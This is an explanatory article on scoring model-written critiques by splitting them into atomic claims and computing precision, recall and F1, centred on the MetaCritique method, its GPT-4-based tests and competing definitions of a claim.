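# Scoring critiques by splitting them into atomic claims: precision, recall and their errors

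## Why critiques are graded claim by claim

A critique is a text that assesses an answer, a code change or a paper, usually by naming its faults. Language models now write many critiques, and researchers need a way to tell good ones from bad. One method is to split a critique into small statements, check each one separately, and report the share that pass.

Suppose the question is what 12 pens cost at $3 each with $5 off the order, and the answer reads "12 × 3 = 36, and 36 − 5 = 32, so the pens cost $32." The correct total is $31. A reviewer writes:

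> The total of $32 is wrong. The multiplication is correct, but the second step adds the discount instead of subtracting it. The total should be $31.

This critique gives the right verdict and the right total, but its explanation of the mistake is false. It says the second step adds, when that step actually subtracts and gets a result one too high. A reader who relied on the critique would look for the wrong error.

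Much of the interest in grading critiques comes from the use of models to check other models' work. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that a model automatically reviews every internal pull request (a proposed change to shared code). The artificial intelligence conference AAAI-26 added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, according to King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. Such reviewers can be good and still make things up. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes 2024 work by McAleese and colleagues on models trained to criticise code. Those models caught more bugs than unaided people, and their critiques won 63% of comparisons with human ones on code with naturally occurring errors. But the models also reported bugs that did not exist, which a count of the bugs found would miss.

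A critique can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, so checking the verdict is not enough either. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which human experts and two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, all preferred the same one of two sets of advertisements. The o3 model gave three of the experts' four reasons, while o3-mini gave none of them and praised the emoji and the layout. A model can also guess correctly when there are only two possible verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports flawed critiques behind some 20–30% of strong models' correct verdicts.

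### One mark or many checks

The simplest way to grade a critique is to ask a judge, either a person or a language model, for one overall mark, say from 1 to 7. The critique of the pens answer might get a 4, but nobody could tell from that mark what the reviewer had got wrong. A second judge might give it a 6 for the correct total or a 2 for the false diagnosis. *Prosa* (2026), a test of language models on Brazilian Portuguese chats, argues that merging many considerations into a single number hides the reasons for it. Doing so reliably also takes a strong judge, while a verdict on one criterion is easier to obtain.

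The alternative starts with decomposition, which splits the critique into atomic claims, the smallest pieces that will be checked separately. A language model normally does the splitting and the checking, and is called the grading model in either role. A specific question such as "Does the second step add the discount?" has a definite answer, and a reader who doubts the final score can find the claim that lowered it.

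Some evidence suggests that small checks also make judges more consistent. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a collection of unsolved biomedical questions, first had model judges score answers freely along a few broad dimensions, then switched to a fixed checklist for each question. The rank correlation between judges, which is 1 when two judges put the answers in the same order, rose from 0.35 to 0.82. Most of that gain probably comes from every judge using the same list, so judges who each split a critique in their own way would not get all of it. The correlations also measure agreement only among models, and the paper leaves the comparison with human experts for later work.

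### Precision, recall and F1

The hypothesis critique is the critique being graded. The reference critique, written by a person or a model, contains the points that a good critique should make. The reference answer is an answer taken as correct, which the grading model uses to check claims about the criticised answer. In the pens example, suppose the reference critique is: "The total is wrong. The multiplication is right, but there is a slip in the subtraction. The total should be $31. Adding the discount back to the result would have exposed the slip."

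| Taken from | Atomic claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis critique | The total of $32 is wrong | Is it true? | Yes |
| Hypothesis critique | The multiplication is correct | Is it true? | Yes |
| Hypothesis critique | The second step adds the discount | Is it true? | No |
| Hypothesis critique | The total should be $31 | Is it true? | Yes |
| Reference critique | The total is wrong | Does the hypothesis critique contain it? | Yes |
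| Reference critique | The multiplication is right | Does the hypothesis critique contain it? | Yes |
| Reference critique | There is a slip in the subtraction | Does the hypothesis critique contain it? | No |
| Reference critique | The total should be $31 | Does the hypothesis critique contain it? | Yes |
| Reference critique | Adding the discount back would have exposed the slip | Does the hypothesis critique contain it? | No |

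Precision is the share of the hypothesis critique's claims that pass a check, here 3 of 4, or 0.75. This is factual precision, because the check is whether each claim is true. Some methods instead use matched precision, the share of claims that correspond to one in the reference critique. Recall is the share of the reference critique's claims that the hypothesis critique contains or implies, here 3 of 5, or 0.60.

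F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A critique containing only the claim "The total is wrong" would have perfect precision and a recall of 0.20. Its F1 would be 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.60. A critique that listed every conceivable fault would have high recall and poor precision.

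Scores for a set of critiques can be averaged in two ways. A micro average pools the claims from all the critiques and computes one score, so longer critiques carry more weight. A macro average scores each critique first and then averages the scores. If the pens critique has 3 true claims out of 4 and a longer critique has 4 out of 16, micro precision is 7/20, or 0.35, while macro precision is the mean of 0.75 and 0.25, or 0.50.

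The choice between micro and macro averaging can decide a comparison. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced this kind of scoring for critiques, reports both averages from the same human labels. Critiques written by people had a micro F1 of 62.62, against 61.19 for critiques written by models, but the macro F1 scores were almost level, at 58.24 and 58.20. Combining the human critiques' macro precision of 85.37 and recall of 50.97 directly would give an F1 of about 63.8. The lower reported figure is consistent with computing F1 for each critique and then averaging, in which case a critique with almost no recall scores close to zero however high its precision.

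### What the method costs

A grading model that handles each claim in its own call needs eleven calls for the pens critique, two to split the texts and nine to check the claims. An overall mark takes one. Each extra call adds a chance of error. If the model got each check right 90% of the time, independently, it would get all nine right in only 39% of cases. A single wrong check does limited damage, since it moves precision by a quarter or recall by a fifth, but the model can also make mistakes when it splits the texts.

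Timings from the related task of checking long answers for factual errors suggest how long claim-by-claim grading takes. *VeriFastScore* (2025) found that VeriScore, an older tool that extracts claims and then verifies them in sequence, took an average of 83 seconds of model time and another 21 seconds to retrieve evidence. A replacement that extracts and verifies claims in one pass took 9.5 and 13.5 seconds respectively, so a good part of the time goes to working claim by claim rather than to splitting the text into claims.

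Splitting also may not improve the judgment. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested this on answers, not critiques. Judge models were given a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate as fully, partly or not supported by the reference. Omissions counted against the candidate. On ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, half of the candidates contained only half of the reference's content. Judges that split the candidate into claims were 7 to 16 percentage points less accurate than judges that applied an overall rubric, because a list of an answer's claims does not show what the answer leaves out. Judges that split the reference and checked the candidate for each piece were 12.5 to 21 points more accurate than those using the rubric, and used 28–29% more tokens. On TruthfulQA, where the bad candidates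 are common misconceptions, splitting the candidate did at least as well as the rubric.

The size of the ASQA result is partly due to how the test was built, since cutting a reference in half creates exactly the kind of fault that splitting the reference will find. On 60 examples that Zhang labelled by hand to a looser standard, splitting the candidate did better than the rubric. The direction of the ASQA result still makes sense for critiques. Splitting the hypothesis critique exposes false claims and splitting the reference critique exposes missing points, so a grader who wants to find both has to split both.

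### Where the idea comes from

Researchers who evaluated question-answering systems and summaries had worked out how to measure precision and recall this way before anyone applied the method to critiques, starting with recall. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a trial at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology with 25 questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" A human assessor read all the systems' responses and the question writer's own definition, then listed "nuggets", facts that one can mark as present or absent. The assessor then looked for each nugget in each response. Some nuggets were vital, meaning that any good definition must have them, and recall was the share of these that the response contained.

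Precision defeated the assessors. It requires a count of everything a response contains, and they found that unworkable. (How many concepts are there in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'"?) Recall alone would not do either, since a system that returned the entire document collection would get a perfect score. Voorhees let length stand in for precision. Each nugget found earned a response 100 characters, and a response longer than its allowance had a precision of allowance divided by length. The final score used the general form of the F-measure,

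F = (β² + 1)PR / (β²P + R),

with β set to 5 to favour recall heavily. F1 is the case β = 1. With β = 5 the pens critique would score 0.60, practically the same as its recall.

The Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published in 2004, applied a similar procedure to summaries. Evaluators split a reference summary into content units smaller than a sentence and looked for each unit in a system-generated summary. *QAPyramid* (2024) criticises the method for not defining units systematically, which leaves annotators to produce units that vary in content and size.

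In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) reduced the annotator's task to one yes-or-no decision about a single fact. They wrote "atomic content units" from reference summaries, and crowd workers checked whether each unit appeared in the output of summarisation systems. Agreement among the workers was about 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.66 and 0.49 in two earlier collections. This is decent evidence that small questions are easier to answer consistently, but it covers only the matching, because the researchers wrote all the units themselves. Their score again measured recall, and they again had to add a penalty for long texts.

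*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reversed the direction by splitting the text under evaluation, a biography written by a language model. Annotators revised a model's draft list of atomic facts, and a second group checked each fact against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 facts each, of which Wikipedia supported 58% on average. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit, since 40% of ChatGPT's mixed supported and unsupported facts. Having a model draft the list made the count that Voorhees's assessors had given up on feasible, though still not cheap at $4 a biography. FActScore measures only precision, so a model can raise its score by writing less, which is the reverse of the earlier loophole.

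*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) contrasts nuggets with claims. Nuggets belong to a question, come from a pool of sources and are used to test whether a response covers what matters, while claims come from one response and are used to test whether it is true. Critique grading computes recall as nugget methods do and factual precision as FActScore does.

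### What is different about a critique

Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist of verifiable statements, not debatable ones, and their score is based on the assumption that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact. Critiques fit that assumption less well, partly because a critique is about another text. Whether "the total is wrong" is true depends on the answer being critiqued, so the grading model can't check it against an encyclopedia. It has to read the question and the answer, and often needs a reference answer too, which may itself contain mistakes.

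Critiques also contain judgments and advice. Sun and colleagues define a critique as feedback that points out errors and offers suggestions the writer can act on. In one of their worked examples, an atomic claim is that the model should give a clearer and more concise explanation, and the grading model has to label it true or false like any other. Some advice can be checked. The reference critique suggests adding the discount back to $32, which gives $37, not $36, and so would have exposed the slip. Advice to put each step on its own line could not be checked by a similar calculation. The closest test would be to ask whether other competent reviewers would have said the same.

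## How MetaCritique works and how it was tested

Sun and colleagues built MetaCritique to score critiques claim by claim. It takes a question, a model's answer and a critique of that answer. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, writes the references, splits the critiques into claims, which the paper calls Atomic Information Units (AIUs), and judges them. The results below describe models from 2023 and early 2024. Newer models would probably label claims more accurately, but they would not remove the main doubts about the tests, which come from the tests' design.

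### The three steps

First, GPT-4 writes a reference answer to the question and a reference critique of the model's answer. Sun and colleagues use a model here because human references take a lot of work and usually do not exist. Next, GPT-4 splits the hypothesis critique and the reference critique into claims. Finally, it labels each claim from the hypothesis critique "true" or "false", and labels each claim from the reference critique by whether the hypothesis critique states or logically implies it (entailment).

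| Task | GPT-4's input | GPT-4's output |
|---|---|---|
| Write the reference answer | The question | An answer |
| Write the reference critique | The question and the model's answer | A critique with comments and suggestions |
| Split a critique | The critique alone | A list of claims |
| Judge a hypothesis claim | The question, the model's answer, the reference answer and the claim | Reasoning, then true or false |
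| Judge a reference claim | The hypothesis critique and the claim | Reasoning, then entailed or not |

The prompts for splitting and judging also contain four worked examples each. If the hypothesis critique has m claims h₁ … hₘ and the reference critique has n claims r₁ … rₙ, factual precision P and critique recall R are

P = (1/m) Σ T(hᵢ)

R = (1/n) Σ E(rⱼ)

where T(hᵢ) is 1 if GPT-4 labels the claim true and 0 otherwise, and E(rⱼ) is 1 if GPT-4 labels the claim entailed and 0 otherwise. F1 combines P and R as before.

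The prompt that has GPT-4 write the reference critique doesn't include the reference answer, so the two can disagree. If the reference answer is right but the reference critique accepts the model's wrong answer, a hypothesis critique that rejects the wrong answer would gain precision and lose recall for the same correct statement.

The splitting prompt includes neither the question nor the answer. It contains instructions to extract "check-worthy" claims that make sense on their own, and a warning that "the answer" in a critique may mean the model's answer or the correct one. GPT-4 has to infer which is meant from the critique's wording.

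In the prompt for judging whether a claim is true, the question is always correct, and the reference answer is more reliable than the model's answer but may have flaws. GPT-4 can therefore overrule its own reference answer. One worked example is the vague claim that an answer about a dog on a beach "provides a clear and concise explanation". It is labeled false because the answer doesn't mention which way the dog was moving, and the question depended on that.

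With the entailment prompt, GPT-4 checks whether a claim follows from the hypothesis critique, not whether the claim is true, and it doesn't see the original question. The worked examples allow fairly free inference. In one, a critique that says an answer lacks details such as the victim's age entails the claim that a good summary should give the dead person's age. Another example is too strict. It treats "the answer could be more concise" as contradicting a claim that the answer needs more specific details, although an answer can be both long-winded and short on specifics.

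Grading a typical model-written critique takes about 19 calls: two to write the references, two to split the critiques into claims, and about 15 to judge the claims. The references and their claims can be reused for any other critique of the same answer. Users can also supply their own reference answer, reference critique, and list of the reference critique's claims instead of relying on GPT-4's, according to PyPI's *Evaluate the Quality of Critique*, the project page for the released Python package.

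### Kevin and Nick

The paper works through one example in full. The task is to decide whether Kevin or Nick is the injured athlete in bed, given that the injury is why Kevin is far more physically versatile than Nick. The reference answer is Nick. The model answers Kevin, but then explains that Kevin is uninjured and Nick is in bed. In the hypothesis critique, Vicuna-33B, an open model, calls the answer correct and asks only for a clearer justification.

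| Taken from | Claim (shortened) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis critique | The answer is correct | False |
| Hypothesis critique | The justification is not clear | True |
| Hypothesis critique | The justification could be improved | True |
| Hypothesis critique | It should focus on Kevin being versatile because he is uninjured | False |
| Hypothesis critique | Kevin can perform various activities | True |
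| Hypothesis critique | Nick is injured and confined to bed | True |
| Hypothesis critique | The explanation should be more concise and clear | True |
| Reference critique | The answer is incorrect | Not entailed |
| Reference critique | The correct answer is Nick | Not entailed |
| Reference critique | The question implies that the person in bed is less versatile | Entailed |
| Reference critique | The model seems to have misunderstood the context | Not entailed |
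| Reference critique | The model should interpret the question correctly before answering | Entailed |

Precision is 5/7, or 0.71, and recall is 2/5, or 0.40. The harmonic mean of the two is

F1 = 2 × (5/7) × (2/5) / (5/7 + 2/5) = 20/39 ≈ 0.51

The published paper prints 10/39 both times it shows the example. Leaving out the factor of 2 gives that number, so it is almost certainly a mistake and not a different definition.

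The critique gets a precision of 5/7 even though it is wrong about whether the answer is correct, which matters most. Of its five true claims, three make much the same complaint about the justification and two repeat facts from the model's answer. Each of these claims counts as much as the false verdict. Anyone who followed this critique would keep the wrong option and tidy up the explanation.

An overall mark could have been much harsher than the F1 of 0.51. Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade critiques from 1 to 7, on a scale where a critique that calls a wrong answer correct gets a 2. The F1 of 0.51 is only a little below 0.58, the average for the study's model-written critiques when scored from human labels.

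One of the recall labels also looks generous. The hypothesis critique accepts the model's reading of the question, so it is hard to see how it entails that the model should have read the question correctly. There are only five reference claims, so reversing this one label would reduce recall to 1/5 and lower F1 by about 0.2, to about 0.31.

### The test set

To test the method, Sun and colleagues took 100 questions with flawed model answers from Shepherd, a collection of questions, answers and critiques. The questions come from 16 public datasets and cover question answering, reasoning, summarisation and entailment. The researchers left out tasks such as code generation, where finding the error requires special tools.

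Each answer came with one human-written critique from Shepherd. The researchers added two critiques from models picked at random from GPT-3.5 and seven open models. This gave 300 hypothesis critiques, and GPT-4 wrote 100 reference critiques. Sun and colleagues report in the preprint that splitting all 400 critiques produced 2,653 claims. Human-written critiques averaged 3.31 claims, model-written hypothesis critiques 8.10 and reference critiques 7.02.

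Two postgraduate students then labelled the claims in the third step instead of GPT-4, and a third student checked their work and settled disagreements. Sun and colleagues computed precision, recall and F1 from these human labels and call the results the gold scores.

When all the claims are pooled, 87.6% of those in human-written critiques were true, compared with 71.9% in model-written ones. Human-written critiques covered 48.7% of the reference claims, and model-written ones covered 53.3%. On average, a human-written critique contained 3.3 claims, of which 0.4 were false, and covered 3.4 of the 7.0 reference claims. A model-written critique contained 8.1 claims, of which 2.3 were false, and covered 3.7. The models made more than twice as many claims and over five times as many false ones, but covered only slightly more of the reference claims. The two groups have nearly equal F1 scores,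 so F1 does not show this difference.

The models' small advantage in recall may not mean much, because critiques from similar systems with similar instructions are likely to mention similar things. GPT-4 wrote the reference critiques, and GPT-3.5 worked from exactly the same prompt. The other models had the same instructions in a slightly different format. Sun and colleagues chose not to compare human-written and model-written critiques in pairs because differences in writing style could mislead, and the same worry applies to comparing their averages.

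The test set also has no sound answers, so it cannot show whether a reviewer invents faults in work that has none. That failure matters a lot in practice. *CriticEval* (2024), a benchmark of models' ability to critique, did include correct answers, and it reports that better answers are harder to critique well.

### How accurately models label claims

Sun and colleagues compared several models' labels with the human gold labels. They also had another postgraduate, who had not worked on the gold labels, label 100 randomly chosen claims. The table gives the percentage of labels that matched. The first row is calculated from the gold scores and gives the result of assigning every claim the more common label.

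| Source of labels | Truth, human-written critiques | Truth, model-written critiques | Entailment, human-written critiques | Entailment, model-written critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same label every time | 87.6 | 71.9 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Best open model (WizardLM) | 79.8 | 72.3 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.9 | 77.3 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4 | 89.1 | 88.0 | 85.5 | 86.8 |
| Another postgraduate | 90.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 85.0 |

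GPT-4 did about as well as the extra postgraduate on all four tasks. The human percentages are each based on 100 claims and have a margin of error of about 7 points, so the table does not show that either was better. It also suggests that people disagree on about one claim in seven, which limits how closely any model could match the gold labels.

GPT-4's 89.1% accuracy in judging whether claims in human-written critiques were true is its weakest result, although it looks the most impressive. Only 41 of the 331 claims were false, so a grader that always answered "true" would score 87.6%. GPT-4 mislabelled 36 claims. Its accuracy would be the same whether it caught only 5 of the false claims and made no other mistakes, or caught all 41 and wrongly rejected 36 true ones, but those two graders would be very different to work with. On entailment, GPT-4 scored more than 30 points above a grader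 that always gave the same label, which is much better evidence that it can do the task.

To test the value of writing the reference answer in advance, Sun and colleagues ran a variant of the truth task in which GPT-4 had to write the answer and judge the claim in one step. Its accuracy fell from 89.1% to 86.4% on human-written critiques (9 fewer correct labels out of 331) and from 88.0% to 81.5% on model-written ones (105 fewer out of 1,620). They conclude that the method needs a reference answer written in advance.

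That is a reasonable reading for model-written critiques, but some of the drop could come from GPT-4 no longer having the original reference answer that the human labellers used, whether or not that answer was right. When GPT-4 wrote its own answer, it may sometimes have reached a different one and judged the claim against that.

### Comparison with a single mark

The next test compared how closely each grading method's scores matched the gold F1. The table shows Pearson correlations, which are 1 when two sets of scores rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

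| Method | Human-written critiques | Model-written critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 mark from 1 to 7 | 0.508 | 0.390 |
| MetaCritique F1, open models | 0.730 | 0.709 |
| MetaCritique precision, GPT-4 | 0.355 | 0.667 |
| MetaCritique recall, GPT-4 | 0.844 | 0.831 |
| MetaCritique F1, GPT-4 | 0.841 | 0.886 |

Rank correlations show the same pattern. MetaCritique's F1 had correlations of 0.836 on human-written critiques and 0.899 on model-written ones, compared with 0.503 and 0.379 for the single mark.

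Most of the agreement comes from recall, which largely determines F1 because it is usually the lower of the two scores here. On human-written critiques, recall alone did as well as F1. Precision did badly on these critiques, and Sun and colleagues suggest this is because people make few factual mistakes, so their precision scores differ little.

Recall also explains how the open models reached a correlation above 0.7 with gold F1. Their entailment labels, which determine recall, were decent. Their truth labels were less accurate than labeling every claim true on human-written critiques, and barely more accurate on model-written ones. A high correlation with gold F1 is therefore weak evidence that a grader can spot a false claim.

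Sun and colleagues also checked how often each method preferred whichever of the two model-written critiques of an answer had the higher gold F1. MetaCritique with GPT-4 did so 77% of the time, and the single mark did so 33% of the time. The other four methods, including asking GPT-4 to compare the two critiques directly, fell between 47% and 69%.

The 33% is below the roughly 50% that a coin toss would get, probably because of ties. GPT-4 gives whole marks on a seven-point scale, and when two critiques get the same mark, there is no preference to count as agreement. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that when models gave answers an overall rating without a reference to compare against, their marks often tied, bunched near the top of the scale and varied from one run to the next. Part of the 44-point gap probably reflects the coarse scale rather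 than poor judgment about critiques.

Sun and colleagues then used MetaCritique with GPT-4 to rank critics. AUTO-J, an open model trained to write critiques, had the highest F1 (71.1), followed by GPT-3.5 (68.7), the open critique model UltraCM (67.8), the human writers from Shepherd (64.0) and the open model SelFee (54.2). The human writers had the highest precision, 83.2%.

The human writers' recall on this leaderboard was 60.7%, but the human labels in the test set gave Shepherd's critiques an average recall of only 51.0%. If the leaderboard used the same 100 critiques, which is unclear from the paper, GPT-4 scored critics' recall about 10 points too high, and most of its entailment errors were in the critics' favour. Correlation would not reveal this, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

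### What the gold scores share with the method

The "gold" scores are less independent of GPT-4 than their name suggests. The human labellers supplied only the labels, working with GPT-4's reference answers, reference critiques and lists of claims. MetaCritique's own score uses the same claims and formula, but with GPT-4's labels. The correlations of 0.841 and 0.886 therefore measure how well GPT-4 reproduces human labels once the earlier steps are fixed, and do not test those steps.

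The critique of the pens answer in the previous section shows how an error could go unnoticed. If GPT-4 had left out the false claim that the second step adds the discount, both the human labellers and GPT-4 would have judged all three remaining claims true. Both precision scores would have been 1.00, although the critique contains a false diagnosis. Similarly, if a reference critique overlooks the main fault in an answer, a critique that finds the fault gets no credit for it in either recall score.

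The comparison with the single mark also gives MetaCritique an advantage, because it had both of the references used for the gold scores. GPT-4 gave the single mark after seeing only the question, the answer and the critique, so it had to work out the correct answer before judging whether the critique's verdict was right.

The two methods also measure different things. The seven-point scale reserves marks of 4 and above for critiques that judge the answer correctly, while gold F1 counts the verdict as one claim among several. Even a flawless judge using the seven-point scale would give the Kevin critique a very low mark, though its gold F1 could be near average. The judge's scores would then correlate imperfectly with gold F1 without being wrong.

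### Evidence from outside the gold scores

Sun and colleagues asked two postgraduate students to rate GPT-4's work on the earlier steps from 1 to 7 and allowed them to search online. The reference answers averaged 6.51 and the reference critiques 6.56. The lists of claims averaged 6.72 for human-written critiques, 6.57 for model-written ones and 6.79 for reference critiques.

These high ratings make it unlikely that GPT-4 often lost or invented claims, so errors like the one above, where a false diagnosis disappears in the split, should be rare. But the rating guide covers only whether a list contains all the important claims without extra or redundant information, not how finely to split them, so two lists of different lengths could both get a 7. For example, merging the Kevin critique's three complaints about the justification into one would change its precision from 5/7 to 3/5 without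 losing any content.

The ratings of the references leave more room for error. The guide limits an incorrect reference answer to a score of at most 3. An average of 6.51 could still include about 12 wrong answers in 100, if each of those got a 3 and all the rest got a 7. There may have been far fewer, but the average alone cannot rule this out. The raters judged the reference critiques on essentially the same seven-point scale that GPT-4 used for its single marks, so the claim-by-claim method still depends on overall marks to check its references, although people gave these marks.

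Later studies of models grading answers suggest how a wrong reference can affect grading. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had models answer a question themselves before grading someone else's answer, much as GPT-4 does in MetaCritique. This made the models much better at spotting wrong answers when their own answer was right, but when it was wrong they got worse and could mark down correct answers for disagreeing with it. Incomplete references cause a milder problem. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), reference-based grading of 624 answers wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references had gaps.

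Supplying a better reference may not fully solve this. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and Kang (2026) replaced correct reference answers with incorrect ones and found that grading models often disregarded the reference and relied on what they had learned in training. Common changes to the prompt did not fix this. In that experiment, what the models had learned was often more accurate than the reference, but disregarding the reference could do harm when a user's reference is right and the model is wrong. All these studies tested the grading of answers, so the size of the effects for critiques is unknown.

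The refinement test relies less on the gold labels, because revised answers can be compared without agreeing on a list of claims. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4 a question, an answer and a critique, and told it to revise the answer by following every suggestion. They did this with both model-written critiques of each answer, then compared the two revisions. The critique that a good grading method scores higher should usually lead to the better revision.

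Human judges preferred the revision based on the critique MetaCritique chose in 51% of cases and the other revision in 27%, with ties in the rest. If each of the 100 pairs counted once, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred. When GPT-4 judged the revisions, the split was 48% to 30%, a gap that chance would produce more often.

The results for the two methods that asked GPT-4 for an overall opinion, by single mark or by direct comparison, depended on who judged the revisions. When GPT-4 judged, the critiques these methods preferred won 44% of the time and lost about 30%, almost as good as MetaCritique. When people judged, they won 24% and 29% of the time, respectively, and lost 47% and 50%. GPT-4 had no reference answer when it compared either the critiques or the revisions, so it may have been misled by the same mistakes both times. If so, the human verdicts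 are more trustworthy, and they clearly favour MetaCritique. The paper does not explain how it chose a "better" critique when two single marks tied, which makes the single-mark result harder to interpret.

This is the best evidence that MetaCritique's scores track something useful, because it covers the whole method, including the references and the splitting, and the outcome does not depend on GPT-4's claims. Research on training reward models (models that score answers) points in a similar direction. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), which used MetaCritique scores in its analysis of critique quality, trained reward models on examples with critiques attached. Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo improved the models' accuracy, while critiques from a small Llama 2 model made one of them worse. Critique quality therefore affects reward models, but the experiment did not test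 whether MetaCritique measures it better than another method would.

None of these results shows that splitting critiques into claims is what helps, because MetaCritique also uses references and the single mark does not. Separating the two effects would require a single mark from GPT-4 given the same reference answer and reference critique, and that comparison is missing.

*CriticEval* comes close to running this test. GPT-4 drafted reference critiques, with correct answers supplied for mathematics and coding, and human experts revised the drafts. GPT-4 then scored each critique being evaluated from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference critique, whose score was fixed at 8. *CriticEval* found that these scores agreed closely with human judgments and were much less reliable without the references. It also says that whether MetaCritique's results extend to other tasks and kinds of critique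 is unclear.

*CriticEval* used different tasks and its references had human corrections, so its numbers can't be compared directly with MetaCritique's. But they make it likely that references account for a good part of MetaCritique's lead over the single mark. Later work has kept the precision and recall scores but changed the source of the references. Wang and colleagues' *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, for example, uses critiques written by people.

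## What counts as one claim

Precision and recall are both fractions of a count of claims, so they depend on how the grading model splits a critique. Sun and colleagues define their Atomic Information Unit as the smallest unit that conveys a piece of information by itself. They want a score to reflect how much correct information a critique contains, but nobody can measure that directly, so they count units instead. This works only if the units contain roughly equal amounts of information. Other researchers have split critiques into different kinds of units for different purposes.

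### Definitions in use

MultiCritique, the system in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), uses a larger unit. Each unit names one specific flaw in an answer and has five parts: the flaw's location, a description, a suggested revision, the criterion it falls under and its severity. Four models write their critiques directly in this form, so nobody has to split them afterwards. GPT-4 then sorts the units by quality and builds a final critique from the sound ones to use as training data. A unit therefore has to be something GPT-4 can keep, correct or throw away.

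*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) counts one problem that needs one fix as one claim. Gusev wanted to know how often reviewers of the same scientific paper raise the same problems. Gusev therefore wrote the extraction prompt to pick out problems that the authors would each answer with one fix or one reply, and to leave out praise and summaries. If two reviewers object to the same assumption on different grounds, their objections count as one claim because the authors have only one thing to fix.

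In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a generative reward model, which writes a critique of two answers and then picks the better one. To test its critiques against human ones, they had a language model extract "evaluative claims", each with a verbatim quote from the critique. The extracted claims include vague praise and unsupported assertions, because the aim is to grade what the reward model actually wrote, including padding.

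The same paper uses two other units. During training, a second model lists one to five decisive points that a good critique of the two answers should cover. For another test, Li and colleagues borrowed the "key argument" from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. A key argument is a reason strong enough to justify the final choice on its own. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, that error is the only key argument.

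*PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) compares machine-written reviews of conference papers with human ones. Its units are atomic strengths and weaknesses, so praise counts as well as criticism. A model matches the strengths and weaknesses in the machine-written review to those that human reviewers noted.

### One critique, several counts

Suppose the question is by what percentage a new bus lane cut journey times, and the answer reads "Journeys fell from 30 minutes to 24, a cut of 25%." The correct figure is 20%, since 6/30 = 0.20. The answer divided by 24 instead. A reviewer writes:

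> The answer is clearly written, but its figure of 25% is wrong because it divides the six minutes saved by the new journey time. It also gives no source for the journey times, so a reader cannot check them. Overall, the answer is wrong.

The table applies each definition by hand. It also includes the crudest rule, which is to copy out whole sentences.

| Unit | Claims | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest self-sufficient statement (MetaCritique) | The answer is clearly written; 25% is wrong; the answer divides the saving by the new time; it gives no source; a reader cannot check the times; the answer is wrong | 6 |
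| Evaluative claim with a quote (EnGRICH) | The answer is clearly written; 25% is wrong because of the division; the times have no source, so a reader cannot check them | 3 |
| Strength or weakness (PRAIB) | Clear writing; wrong percentage; no source | 3 |
| Whole sentence | The three sentences as they stand | 3 |
| Flaw with its location and a suggested revision (MultiCritique) | Wrong percentage; no source | 2 |
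| Problem that needs one fix | Wrong percentage; no source | 2 |
| Key argument | Wrong percentage | 1 |

Two ways of splitting a critique can give the same number of claims but different claims. Splitting by whole sentence and by evaluative claim both give three, but the first sentence mixes praise with a fault, so a single label of true or false does not fit it well. Counting flaws and counting fixes could also give different totals. If the answer repeated the 25% in a closing line, a method that counts each flaw by location might count the mistake twice, though one recalculation would still fix both.

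MetaCritique's prompt also allows counts other than six. One worked example in the prompt drops the remark that an answer is "adequate", which suggests dropping "clearly written" too. Another keeps a conclusion and its reason in one claim. Following both examples would reduce the six claims to four.

### Three demands that conflict

MetaCritique's splitting prompt requires each claim to be atomic, so that one label fits all of it; self-contained, because the grading model will judge it apart from the rest of the critique; and check-worthy, so that trivial truths don't fill the list. Meeting one of these requirements often means partly giving up another.

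Splitting finely produces claims that are not worth checking. In one of the prompt's worked examples, a critique objects to an answer that tries to sweeten bread with flour and says the right choice is powdered sugar, since sugar is sweet. The example splits this critique into four claims, the last of which is "Sugar is sweet." That is true whatever the answer says, so a grader learns very little about the critique by checking it. In another example, about sunlight as a source of heat, four of the six claims are about sunlight, such as that it comes to Earth, and only two are about the answer or the correct option. Under Gusev's rule, each critique would probably contain just one problem, the wrong choice of option.

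One reason to count such premises is that some may be false. A critic who wrote that flour is sweet would mislead the reader, and a grader that checked only the critic's main complaint might miss the error. But an extractor cannot keep only the false premises, because it chooses the claims before anyone checks them. If it keeps every premise, a critic gets credit for explaining the obvious at length.

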